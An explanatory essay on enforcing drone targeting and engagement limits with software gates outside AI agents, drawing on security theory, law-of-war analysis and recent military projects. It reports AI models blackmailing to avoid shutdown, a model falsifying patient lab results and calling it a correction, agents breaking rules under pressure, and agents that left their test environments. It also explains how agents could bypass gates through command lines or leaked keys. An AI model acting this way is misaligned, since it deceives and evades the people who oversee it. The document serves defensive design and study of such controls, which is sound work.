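# Enforcing targeting and engagement limits outside an AI model

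## What does it mean to enforce a limit outside the model?

Armed forces limit their own use of force in two ways. A targeting limit restricts what they may select for attack, for example by allowing strikes on certain launchers but never on a particular hospital. An engagement limit restricts when, where, how and on whose authority they may use force. For most of military history, the people who did the shooting followed limits that were written in orders, marked on maps or kept in their heads. Some of the work of choosing and attacking targets is now passing to AI agents. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, keep a memory and work through many steps. In 2026 the United States announced a network of agents that search intelligence and offer commanders targeting options, and a start-up showed agents steering an explosive drone into a truck.

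Enforcing a limit outside the model means building it into the system that connects the model to the drone, so that this system blocks a forbidden action whatever the model outputs. The other option is to write the limit into the model's instructions.

### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot turn a propeller or open a file by itself. Its input usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the model's role and the rules it should follow, followed by the user's order. When a task requires an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the values the tool needs. An ordinary program, which developers call a harness or an orchestration loop, reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then produces its next output from the longer text,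 and the cycle repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish three levels. The model interprets and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, tools and loop. The deployed system is a set of agents together with their operators and the organization around them. Most of the confusion about military safeguards seems to come from talking about "the AI" obeying a rule without saying which level enforces it.

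In a hypothetical mission, an agent directs several drones over an area 10 km from west to east and 6 km from south to north. It may act from 14:00 to 16:00. The commander has approved twelve targets, numbered 1 to 12, and the drones carry two munitions between them. The agent has five tools.

| Tool | What the call contains | What follows if the software carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read sensor tracks | An area and a time | The agent receives the positions of detected objects |
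| Plan a route | A start and an end point | The agent receives a path, and nothing moves |
| Move a drone | A drone and a destination | The drone flies there |
| Designate a target | A sensor track | The system marks that object for attack |
| Request weapon release | A drone, a target and a munition | The drone attacks, unless something blocks the request |

Reading tracks and planning a route only return information. Moving a drone can break the limits on area and time. Designating a target can break the limit on what the force may attack. A weapon release is irreversible and can break every limit in the mission at once.

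### An instruction and a gate

Suppose the system prompt includes the instruction "Stay inside the operating area," but the agent calls for a drone to fly to a point 10.4 km east of the western edge, which is 400 meters outside the area. The instruction made such a call less likely, but the harness still carries it out because it has no boundary to check the destination against.

A gate is a check outside the model that allows or blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. For this limit, the gate is a few lines of code between the tool call and the drone. The code compares 10.4 with the limit of 10, refuses the move and returns an error. It does this whether the model misread the map, lost track of the rule over a long task, followed text that an enemy planted in its input, or reasoned its way to an exception, so nobody has to identify the cause before the drone stops.

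The gate on a weapon release has to check the time, the drone's position, the target's number, and the munitions already used against the limits, and confirm that an authorized person has consented. If it gets the time or the munitions count from the agent, the limit still depends on the model. So the gate needs its own clock and its own count, and it has to read the position from the drone's navigation system.

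Several kinds of check can enforce these limits. An allowlist permits only the tools, arguments or destinations it lists; here it would list the five tools, and a call to any other would fail. A signed order is a machine-readable mission authorization with a digital signature, which the agent can read but cannot alter. Here it would state the area and the window. A geofence is a geographic boundary that software or hardware enforces on a vehicle or weapon. The target list contains the objects, or classes of object, that the force may attack, in this case the twelve. A no-strike list contains protected places and objects that the force may not attack, such as a clinic in the area. An approval gate blocks an action until an authorized person consents.

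Unlike all of these, a monitor judges an agent's actions, so it makes mistakes. It is a separate model or program that can block actions or raise an alarm. Its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks.

A gate can only block actions. It doesn't improve the agent's judgment about which of the twelve targets to strike first, or about whether someone is standing next to target 7. Instructions are therefore still useful, and a sensible designer would write the limit into both the instructions and the gate rather than rely on instructions alone.

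### Why an instruction is not enough

The best-known early evidence comes from an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025. Its researchers placed models in a simulated company, gave them goals and access to internal email, and then threatened to replace them or put their goals in conflict. In one run, the model threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair after the emails suggested that it would be shut down. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail attempts and similar misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios. That figure is a maximum from scenarios built to provoke misconduct, and the models behaved ethically once the experimenters removed the threats and conflicts. The more useful finding for limits on agents is that adding plain prohibitions to the system prompt, such as "do not blackmail", reduced the harmful behavior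 without eliminating it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Those models are long out of date, but only some of their successors have nearly overcome the problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), whose current version covers models from the spring of 2026, tested twelve models on 40 scenarios, each worded two ways. The system prompt stated the ethical, legal or safety constraints, and the task added pressure to meet a performance target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but the database held only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients and described the change as a correction of data errors.

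Nine of the twelve models committed intentional violations in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 did so in 62.8% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. Misunderstanding the constraint explains little of this. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had misbehaved rated at least 82% of their bad runs as unethical.

One model broke no rules in 40 scenarios. That is good evidence of compliance, but Li and colleagues calculate that it remains compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 8.8% on scenarios of this kind. The result also applies only to the version tested. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, the violation rate on the same scenarios rose from 6.3% to 21.2%. The wording of a task matters too. In two nearly identical data-analysis tasks, the models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal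 submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. A force that relied on the model's compliance would have to test it again after every update and for every new kind of mission, and each test would still cover only a sample of possible situations.

Where a rule appears also greatly affects how often agents break it. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve open models office tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the order, and in 32.2% when it was in an internal document that the task pointed to. When the researchers added pressure to finish, by instructing the agent to see the task through and reminding it each time it stopped early, the rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. Nearly all the violations of document rules came after the agent had opened the document and the rule had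 been displayed. Rates again varied widely between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b under pressure.

This result looks to me-too military planners uncomfortably familiar in shape.

Rules of engagement usually reach a unit as documents, and a commander who wants results before 16:00 adds the pressure. None of these tests involved weapons, though, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their figures as incident rates for real deployments, so the tests can't be used to estimate how often a targeting agent would leave its area. The tests show that a written limit changes the probability of a violation, by an amount that depends on the model, the wording and where the limit appears.

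### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for gates since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel helping the US Air Force let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program, so a barrier around the machine would not stop them. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource and the permitted actions in the cells. In the drone mission, the agent takes the place of the user in this table.

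One of Anderson's three requirements is that the mechanism must check every action. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. The study's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with that confinement turned off. A check on the "move a drone" tool has the same weakness if the agent has any other way to control the drone.

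The party being checked must also be unable to alter the mechanism. Anderson called this obvious, since a check does not constrain a user who can tamper with it. For an agent, the requirement covers the target list, the map and the clock as well as the gate's code, because an agent that can edit the list of twelve approved targets can add a thirteenth.

Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The Honeywell operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too big. A check that compares 10.4 with 10 is easily small enough. A monitor built on a language model with billions of parameters may be worth having, but it is too big to meet Anderson's standard.

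The Air Force had used "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into its systems. Anderson pointed out in the study that a team could reveal flaws, but that finding none would leave the system's security unknown. A model with a clean benchmark score may likewise still have flaws that the benchmark missed. With a small gate, by contrast, an engineer can check every case and show that none lets a drone cross the line.

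Anderson was writing about shared mainframes, where a reference monitor compares a request with a table and both are inside the computer. The analogy with agents is loose because a military limit concerns the world outside the computer. If a sensor misidentifies a bus as target 7, a gate that meets all three requirements will still allow the strike. Anderson also assumed that the system had correctly identified its users and that its communications were secure, neither of which is safe to assume near an enemy.

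A narrow guarantee is still valuable when no broad one is available. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they do not support broad claims about how agent systems in military command will behave. They think evidence could support narrower claims if testing methods mature, including claims about a bounded mission envelope and constraints that software enforces at runtime. Their paper appeared in August 2026, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their own testing programs in which agents had left their test environments.

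### Agent Network and the Scout AI demonstration

Two American projects show how much depends on where a limit is placed. The Department of War announced the first, Agent Network, on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underlies the military's Maven Smart System, and a newer firm, Lumbra. The department says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

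That statement could be true in two ways. The agents may have no tool that reaches a weapon, in which case the limit holds however the model behaves, or they may have such a tool and an instruction not to use it. The announcement does not specify which, and it promises "rigorous testing" without describing any gate. The person gives approval after the agents have produced the options, so a commander who sees three candidates drawn from hundreds has already left part of the selection to the agents.

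How much happens after the approval depends on the surrounding software. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company in May 2026 that its platform can automate the chain to the point where an operator approves a target and the system links the sensor to the weapon. This does not establish whether Agent Network uses that capability. Oversight of the agents is already a concern inside the Pentagon. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official from outside the program called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

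Scout AI, a Californian start-up, went further in a live demonstration that it publicized in February 2026. A commander gave its Fury system an objective in ordinary language. According to Scout AI (2026), Fury drew up a plan, submitted it for the commander's approval, and then directed a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot reports that a planning model with more than 100 billion parameters delegated to models with about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which detonated an explosive charge against an unarmed truck.

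TechSpot reports that the strike ran without real-time human intervention, while Scout AI says that a human operator stayed in the loop for supervision. Both accounts can be true if the commander approved the plan as a whole and nobody separately approved the detonation. But Scout AI also says that Fury adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so the plan it carries out may differ from the one approved at the start. Only a check at the moment of weapon release could catch that difference.

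Scout AI also says that Fury "enforces fleet-level constraints", including timing and operational authorities. If the planning model enforces these constraints, the same component issues the orders and checks them, and it is much too large to verify. Separate conventional code could enforce them properly, but the company mentions none in its release.

Fury's design leaves room for a limit enforced outside the model. Fury sends each vehicle structured instructions as tool calls in JSON, a standard text format for data. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes a system that leaves each machine's own flight controls in place. A gate between Fury and the flight controller could read every call before the drone moves.

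The Pentagon is seeking software of this type. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator program, which began with an industry challenge in January 2026, aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The department says it will publish the results when the challenge ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, November 19, 2026). One person cannot read every instruction sent to a fleet, so software will have to check most of them.

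## Which limits can be written as rules a machine can check?

A software gate can check an instruction to a drone only against a rule that somebody has written down exactly. "Release no more than two munitions" is easy to write that way, but "Attack only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive" is very hard, because somebody would first have to define "excessive". A few limits look exact, such as "assess the damage after every strike", but a gate could not enforce them even with perfect information.

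### Safety properties

Computer scientists describe a system's behavior as a history, the sequence of steps it takes, and a rule divides histories into permitted and forbidden ones. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Formally, let P be the set of permitted histories. P is a safety property if, for every history x₁, x₂, x₃, … outside P, there is some n such that every history beginning with x₁, …, xₙ is also outside P. "Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't mean that the rule keeps anyone safe, so "attack only hospitals" is also a safety property.

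Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a mechanism that watches a program step by step, and stops it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism must decide based on the steps taken so far. It cannot allow a bad beginning in the hope that the program will make up for it later, because the program might stop right there. If it is going to reject a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

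Two mechanisms of this kind running side by side enforce both rules, so mission planners can write the limits on area, time and munitions as separate checks, each small enough to test completely.

However, a machine cannot check rules about an agent's reasons. Suppose a force forbids its agent to consider a person's religion when selecting targets. Whether religion made a difference depends on what the agent would have selected if the recorded religions had been different, and the history of one mission does not show that. A gate can only enforce a cruder rule, such as denying the agent access to any file that records religion, but a name or home address may still reveal it.

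### What a gate can enforce

Schneider's mechanism could stop a program, which usually loses some work at most. Gates on weapons control actions that can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to AI agents that take irreversible actions, and sets two requirements for a gate. It must be sound, meaning that whatever the agent proposes, the steps the gate lets through never break the rule. It must also be transparent, meaning that if everything the agent proposes is permitted, the gate lets all of it through unchanged. Without transparency the problem would be trivial, since a gate that blocks everything is sound.

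Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the history so far and the facts available to it, which beginnings are still permitted. When these conditions hold, the gate can meet both requirements by tracking the history and blocking exactly those steps that would turn a permitted beginning into a forbidden one. If the rule is not a safety property, there is some forbidden history whose every beginning could still be continued in a permitted way. A perfectly obedient agent might have produced any of these beginnings, so transparency requires the gate to allow every step, and the forbidden history occurs.

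In the hypothetical drone mission, the theory sorts five possible rules as follows.

| Rule | Step at which a violation shows | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release no more than two munitions | The third release | Yes |
| Release nothing without an approval in the last ten minutes | A release more than ten minutes after the latest approval | Yes |
| Follow every strike, eventually, with a damage assessment | None | No |
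| Follow every strike with a damage assessment within 30 minutes | The moment the 30 minutes run out | No |
| Make no new strike until someone has assessed the last one | The next release | Yes |

To enforce the munitions limit, the gate only has to store the number of munitions released and refuse any release once that number reaches two. For the approval limit, it has to store the time of the last approval. If the commander last approved at 14:20, a request at 14:29 passes and a request at 14:31 fails. Ray's examples of enforceable rules are similar: a daily cap on the money an assistant may transfer to any one recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access. Like the approval limit, the daily cap needs a trusted clock.

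The gate cannot enforce a rule that a damage assessment must follow every strike. Suppose a drone strikes target 4 at 14:30 and no assessment has arrived by 14:45. The agent has not broken the rule, because an assessment may still come, and that remains true however long the wait. Even if the rule were definitely broken at some later step, it would be too late to act, because the gate could only have blocked the strike itself, and nothing at 14:30 showed whether anyone would later assess it. Ray's version of this example is a payment that a confirmation must follow. Some software can enforce that rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a force cannot hold back a strike until somebody has assessed its damage.

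Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property but still doesn't make it enforceable. Schneider ran into this problem with a rule that no user may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource. A mechanism can't stop time from passing, even if it stops the program. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a later refinement of the theory that separates the steps a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A mechanism can only observe a deadline expiring or a bus driving into the blast area. The ten-minute approval limit also involves a clock, but only a release can break it, and the gate can block a release.

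A gate can make the next strike wait until someone has assessed the last one. This does not guarantee an assessment, because the agent may stop attacking. The gate is also stricter than the original rule, and Schneider pointed out that stricter substitutes forbid conduct that the original rule allowed. For example, the gate might block a second strike on a launcher that is about to fire, even though somebody would have assessed both strikes within the hour.

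Planners will also want to check a set of rules for mistakes before the mission starts, such as whether the rules ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer that question in general if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can answer it if the counters only go up, the rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and a few further restrictions hold. A count of munitions released fits that form, which is a good reason for the designer of a rule language to allow only counters and comparisons of that kind.

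### Facts and judgments

All of this assumes that the gate receives correct facts. In Ray's example of an assistant that handles email and payments, the gate can add up the transfers itself. But to enforce a ban on sending personal information to unapproved recipients, it has to rely on a classifier to detect personal information, and classifiers make mistakes. The gate then becomes a monitor, and its designers have to trade misses against false alarms.

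In the drone mission, instruments supply the position, the time and the munitions count, and a short calculation shows whether a signature matches an authorized key. Any of these can be wrong, and an enemy will try to falsify the position reading. But people agree on what the right answer would be, so an engineer can measure how often an instrument is wrong.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, also sets limits that require judgment. Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may target combatants, except those who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the principle of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun,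 Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that a number of states and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider such judgments too dependent on values and context to translate into technical indicators. For example, a camera may show a person with raised hands, but whether that person is surrendering depends on what the people nearby are doing, and perhaps on what happened a minute earlier.

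The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and a programmer could encode this doubt, for instance as a minimum confidence score. Bruun and colleagues discussed this with 27 legal experts at a workshop in November 2022. Most, if not all, agreed that such code should serve as a fail-safe on top of human judgment, not replace it. That seems right for gates generally, because a shaky estimate that someone may be a civilian is enough reason to hold fire, but shooting requires more than a shaky estimate that they are a combatant.

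*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a checklist, written with companies in mind, for sorting rules. A rule suits enforcement at the moment of action if software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, its wording is precise, it needs little social or ethical judgment, and a mistake would be hard to undo. For a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" qualifies, but "supplier ranking should remain fair" does not. Koch lists proportionality, in the general sense, among the requirements that need contextual judgment.

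The checklist is a design aid that has not been tested empirically, and it fits weapons poorly. Military proportionality meets the condition about irreversible mistakes better than almost any business rule, but it fails the other three conditions. Nobody knows how to write proportionality as a rule a machine can check, even though this is where a gate is most needed.

### The legal case for limits on target type, area and duration

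A person can avoid the problem by making the judgment beforehand for a limited set of circumstances and using a gate to restrict the weapon to them. The legal case for limits on target type, area and duration rests on much the same idea.

Bruun and colleagues define autonomous weapons as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will attack, or where and when. Yet the law forbids attacks that do not aim at a specific military objective, and attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Bruun and colleagues conclude that the people legally responsible must be able to reasonably foresee and limit what the weapon does. Nobody could do that for a whole province over a month, but a commander has a fair chance of doing it for 60 square kilometers over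 two hours, because the staff can mark clinics, find out when markets close and check which roads are busy.

A limit on target type also reduces what the commander has to foresee, especially when few civilian objects resemble the target, as with an air-defense radar. A limit to "trucks" helps less because civilian trucks are everywhere. Lawyers disagree about how narrow the type has to be. Some read "specific military objective" as allowing a class of targets, while others argue that for an autonomous weapon it must mean one particular target.

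The case for limiting duration is that judgments about an attack can quickly go out of date. A road that was empty at 14:00 may carry a funeral procession at 15:30. On one common reading of the law, a person must therefore make the judgment reasonably close in time to the attack. The United States and the United Kingdom disagree. They see nothing in the rules that prevents heavy reliance on autonomous functions, provided that decisions reflect human agency and humans remain accountable, and they hold that people can make the judgment further in advance if the technology and the circumstances allow it. Someone must still foresee the weapon's effects, so the dispute seems to be more about how long the time limit should be than about whether to have one.

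The law justifies these limits but doesn't set numbers for them, and a treaty that might do so is not close. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. For now, governments and commanders choose the numbers themselves, and in the United States they do so under DoD Directive 3000.09.

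A strike can pass every check of this kind and still be unlawful if something changes inside the boundaries within which the commander made a judgment, such as a funeral starting near the target. The law obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A gate can enforce part of that duty by refusing every later release once a person withdraws permission, but someone still has to notice the change.

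### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted armed robots to apply the law of war themselves. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued for building ethical decision-making into them and suggested an architecture for it. Its best-known component is the "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The governor sits between the robot's control software and the hardware that carries out its actions, and it can block a lethal action before the robot takes it. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone.

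Nothing starts until the system has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. The governor then works through these steps:

1. The control software proposes a lethal action, such as firing on a group of soldiers.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
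3. The governor checks these statements against its forbidding constraints, which encode the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it suppresses the action.
4. It looks for an obligating constraint, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none applies, it suppresses the action as well.
5. A damage estimator searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that breaks no prohibition and keeps the expected damage acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds one, the drone may attack in that way. If not, the governor suppresses the action.

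In the first demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The estimator found a release point for a guided bomb that would spare both buildings, and the governor allowed the strike although it might kill the people in the taxi.

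Some of these limits are ordinary gates. A kill zone is a boundary on a map, and a cemetery can go on a list. The governor can withhold an attack but cannot make the control software propose one, so the obligating constraints act as a second permission rather than require an attack, and the rule remains a safety property.

This objection applies to the damage estimator. Participants in the workshop held by Bruun and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wants to turn these legal judgments into technical indicators must be willing to put numbers on values. The prototype did so with a table that rated the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5 and collateral damage from none to high. A rating of 2 justified low damage, and only a rating of 5 justified high damage. Its designers called the values hypothetical, and for a real weapon somebody would have to decide how many civilian deaths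 destroying a convoy would justify. The prototype also took the hardest part of distinction for granted. Its evidence module received targets that the simulation had already identified, and its designers openly assumed that machines would eventually tell combatants from civilians reliably enough, despite the confusion of battle.

Arkin replies that the proper comparison is with soldiers. In a 2008 interview with the New York Times, he hypothesized that robots "can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He has some legal support, since a handful of states and experts told Bruun and colleagues that the law does not, as such, forbid programming a weapon to compute elements of military advantage and civilian loss.

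This is a reasonable argument about averages, and a machine that made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers would be worth having. But it does not show that the governor works as a gate, which requires an engineer to be able to show that it never lets a particular thing through. Even the claim that the governor does better than soldiers would need evidence from realistic conditions, which a simulation that supplies the correct labels cannot provide. The most defensible part of the governor is the check that compares positions with kill zones and lists of protected places.

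### What testers can still claim

A review of testing practices by Richard and colleagues suggests that established tests are a weak basis for trusting an agent with judgments that a force cannot write as rules. They extracted the practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They found that established tests rely on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and that agents weaken all eight.

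| What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behavior into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to query |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | The set can grow after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences build up |
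| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behavior without any declared change |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation changes |
| Components behave in combination as they did in tests | Agents pass one another text that nobody specified in advance |
| An operator can follow the system and step in | Agents act too fast and on too many things at once |

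One of their invented scenarios shows how the first assumption fails. An agent proposes to move two units. One is a maintenance unit going from one support area to another. The other is screening the main attack, and moving it would leave the attack exposed an hour before it begins. Both moves are classed as unit reassignments, so a tester who samples one case from each class may never see the dangerous one.

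Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents and tests work, without running experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programs may already have better methods. Their doubts about broad claims still seem justified.

Richard and colleagues call gates on high-consequence actions "executable constraints". In one version, engineers prove before deployment that the policy has the properties they want, and at runtime the gate only compares each proposed action with the policy. A weaker version, the behavioral contract, guarantees compliance with at least a stated probability. Richard and colleagues warn that a mission goal in everyday language is much vaguer than anything an engineer can prove, so they recommend the method for the outer limits of a mission.

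The claim "No weapon release goes through after 16:00" is testable because it is about the gate. It covers only a comparison between two times, so a tester can check it without knowing anything about the agent. Testing the claim "This agent will choose its targets well" would mean accounting for everything the agent might ever do. The gate always produces the same output for the same inputs, and it does not change its objective or learn from past missions, so most of the eight assumptions hold for it even where they fail for the agent.

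The assumption about connected tools is an exception. If an agent gains a new tool after certification, the tool may let it bypass the gate, even though the gate would still pass every test. Such a bypass was the weakness Anderson found in the Honeywell computer.

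## How do tool permissions and signed orders restrict an agent?

A designer can limit an agent's use of a tool by leaving the tool out, withholding the credential the tool needs, refusing calls to it by rule, or refusing a call because of its arguments or because of earlier calls. These limits are listed from strongest to weakest, since each one adds something that has to be right for the limit to hold.

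### From a missing tool to a refused call

If the harness contains no program for releasing a weapon, a model that requests a release only gets an error message. This restriction does not depend on correct rules or accurate sensors. It suits agents that only search intelligence and suggest targets. The drawback is that the tool is unavailable for the whole mission, even when the commander wants it.

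A credential is a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that a service requires before it carries out a request. A designer can give the credential to an intermediary and let the agent ask the intermediary to act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that do this. In one, called SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials performs only the operation that matches it. In the hypothetical drone mission, the drones would accept only commands that carry the gate's key. An agent that found another way to send a drone a message still couldn't steer it without the key. But someone may leave a copy of the key where the agent can read it.

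Sometimes both the tool and the key have to stay in place because other missions need them. The gate can then refuse every call to that tool for the current mission. On a reconnaissance flight, for example, it might block all weapon releases, whatever the target. This limit works only if somebody writes and loads the gate's policy correctly and the gate covers every path to the weapon.

Most limits on a strike mission can't take any of these forms, because the agent has to move drones and request releases to do its job. The gate must therefore check each call's arguments, such as the destination, or the calls that came before it. ToolFence, another system in the survey, checks where sensitive argument values came from and whether the agent has stayed within its limit on calls. Other systems store past events as a graph and test each new call against it. These checks can enforce only safety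 properties, and unlike removing a tool, they depend on the gate having the right facts. A time limit, for example, fails if the clock is wrong.

The permission table for the drone mission might look like this.

| Tool | Does the agent have it? | Who holds the key? | Arguments the gate accepts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor tracks | Yes | Gate | Places inside the operating area | None |
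| Plan a route | Yes | No key needed | Start and end inside the area or at the launch point | None |
| Move a drone | Yes | Gate | A drone named in the order; a destination inside the area or at the launch point | Between 14:00 and 16:00, except to return to the launch point |
| Designate a target | Yes | Gate | A track matched to one of targets 1 to 12 | Between 14:00 and 16:00 |
| Request weapon release | Yes | Gate | An armed drone named in the order; a designated target | Between 14:00 and 16:00; fewer than two munitions used; an approval in the last ten minutes |
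| Change the order or the target list | No | Commander's staff | None | None |
| Command line | No | Nobody on this mission | None | None |
| Open network access | No | Nobody on this mission | None | None |

The exception for the launch point is easy to forget. Without it, the gate would refuse to let the drones fly home at 16:00.

When several agents share a mission, separate munitions counts can let them exceed the commander's limit. Suppose the commander authorizes a single strike and two agents each direct an armed drone. If each agent has its own counter, both can respect a limit of one and the force still strikes twice. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy the one item that their user wants. They propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. Checking what remains and reserving it must be one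 indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item.

If a request times out, the reservation has to stay in place until somebody finds out whether the request went through. For a weapon, this means counting the munition as used until the drone reports that it still has it. Similarly, withdrawing a permission stops later requests but doesn't cancel one the agent has already sent.

### Least privilege and the general-purpose tool

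The table applies the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because the agent chooses how to do the task, and different plans require different permissions. In one example from Zhou and Zhang, an assistant writing a report can either process a set of approved records on its own computer or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may require every permission it uses, even though the first produces an equally good report with less access.

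Zhou and Zhang would therefore have the agent check permissions while it is still planning. Among the plans that are good enough for the task, it should look for one that requires only permissions it already has. It should ask for more permissions, propose a more modest result or seek clarification only if it finds no such plan. For a strike mission, there is a good case for ruling out requests for more permissions altogether. The commander's staff would fix the agent's permissions beforehand, and an agent that found no suitable plan would report that it could not do the task.

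A single careless entry in the table, such as a command line, can defeat all its restrictions. A command line runs whatever commands the agent types, so an agent that has one alongside the five mission tools can effectively use every program on that computer, perhaps including one that can contact the drones directly. A gate on tool calls can't contain this. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single accepted call can start other programs, which create temporary files and make their own requests to the operating system. None of these actions passes through the gate as a new tool call. Checking the command before it runs doesn't solve the problem either, because no method can predict in general what a program will do from its text.

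Open network access causes the same problem. A connection that lets an agent read a web page usually also lets it submit a form on that page and contact any other service that responds. If the agent in the drone mission needs wind data, the designer should give it a tool that returns the wind speed at a given point and does nothing else.

### Where current systems place the check

Some agents do need a command line, for instance to write software or defend a network, so the check has to be closer to the files and connections that their commands affect. Three of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey show the effect of moving the check.

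Progent sits between the model and its tools. It checks each call and its arguments against a policy, and it requires approval before anyone can loosen that policy. Because it checks only calls, it can't detect what a tool does after accepting one. If a supplier updates a tool so that it also forwards data to an outside service, but its name and arguments stay the same, the old policy still allows the call.

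ceLLMate sits between a web browser and the internet, and intercepts the requests that the browser sends. This covers effects that a check on tool calls can miss. But a web request doesn't come labeled "purchase", so someone has to work out which requests make up a purchase on each site and keep that list current. Anything the agent does outside the browser also escapes the check.

ZTAC, designed for coding agents, addresses the risk that a name such as a file path will refer to one object when the system checks it and to another when the agent uses it. ZTAC identifies the object itself before making a decision, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. It protects only operations that pass through its own trusted intermediary. Military tracks have a similar weakness, since a tracking system may lose a truck behind a building and attach the truck's track number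 to the next vehicle that comes out. A gate's approval of "track 31" would then apply to the wrong vehicle.

ContractWarden, a system by Cui and colleagues, puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Before a task starts, a person marks each listed file "allow", "deny" or "no egress". An agent may read a no-egress file, but from then on the kernel blocks it from the network. The restriction also passes to any program the agent starts, any file it writes, and other programs that read that file. A force could therefore let an agent work with a target list but stop it from sending the list over the network.

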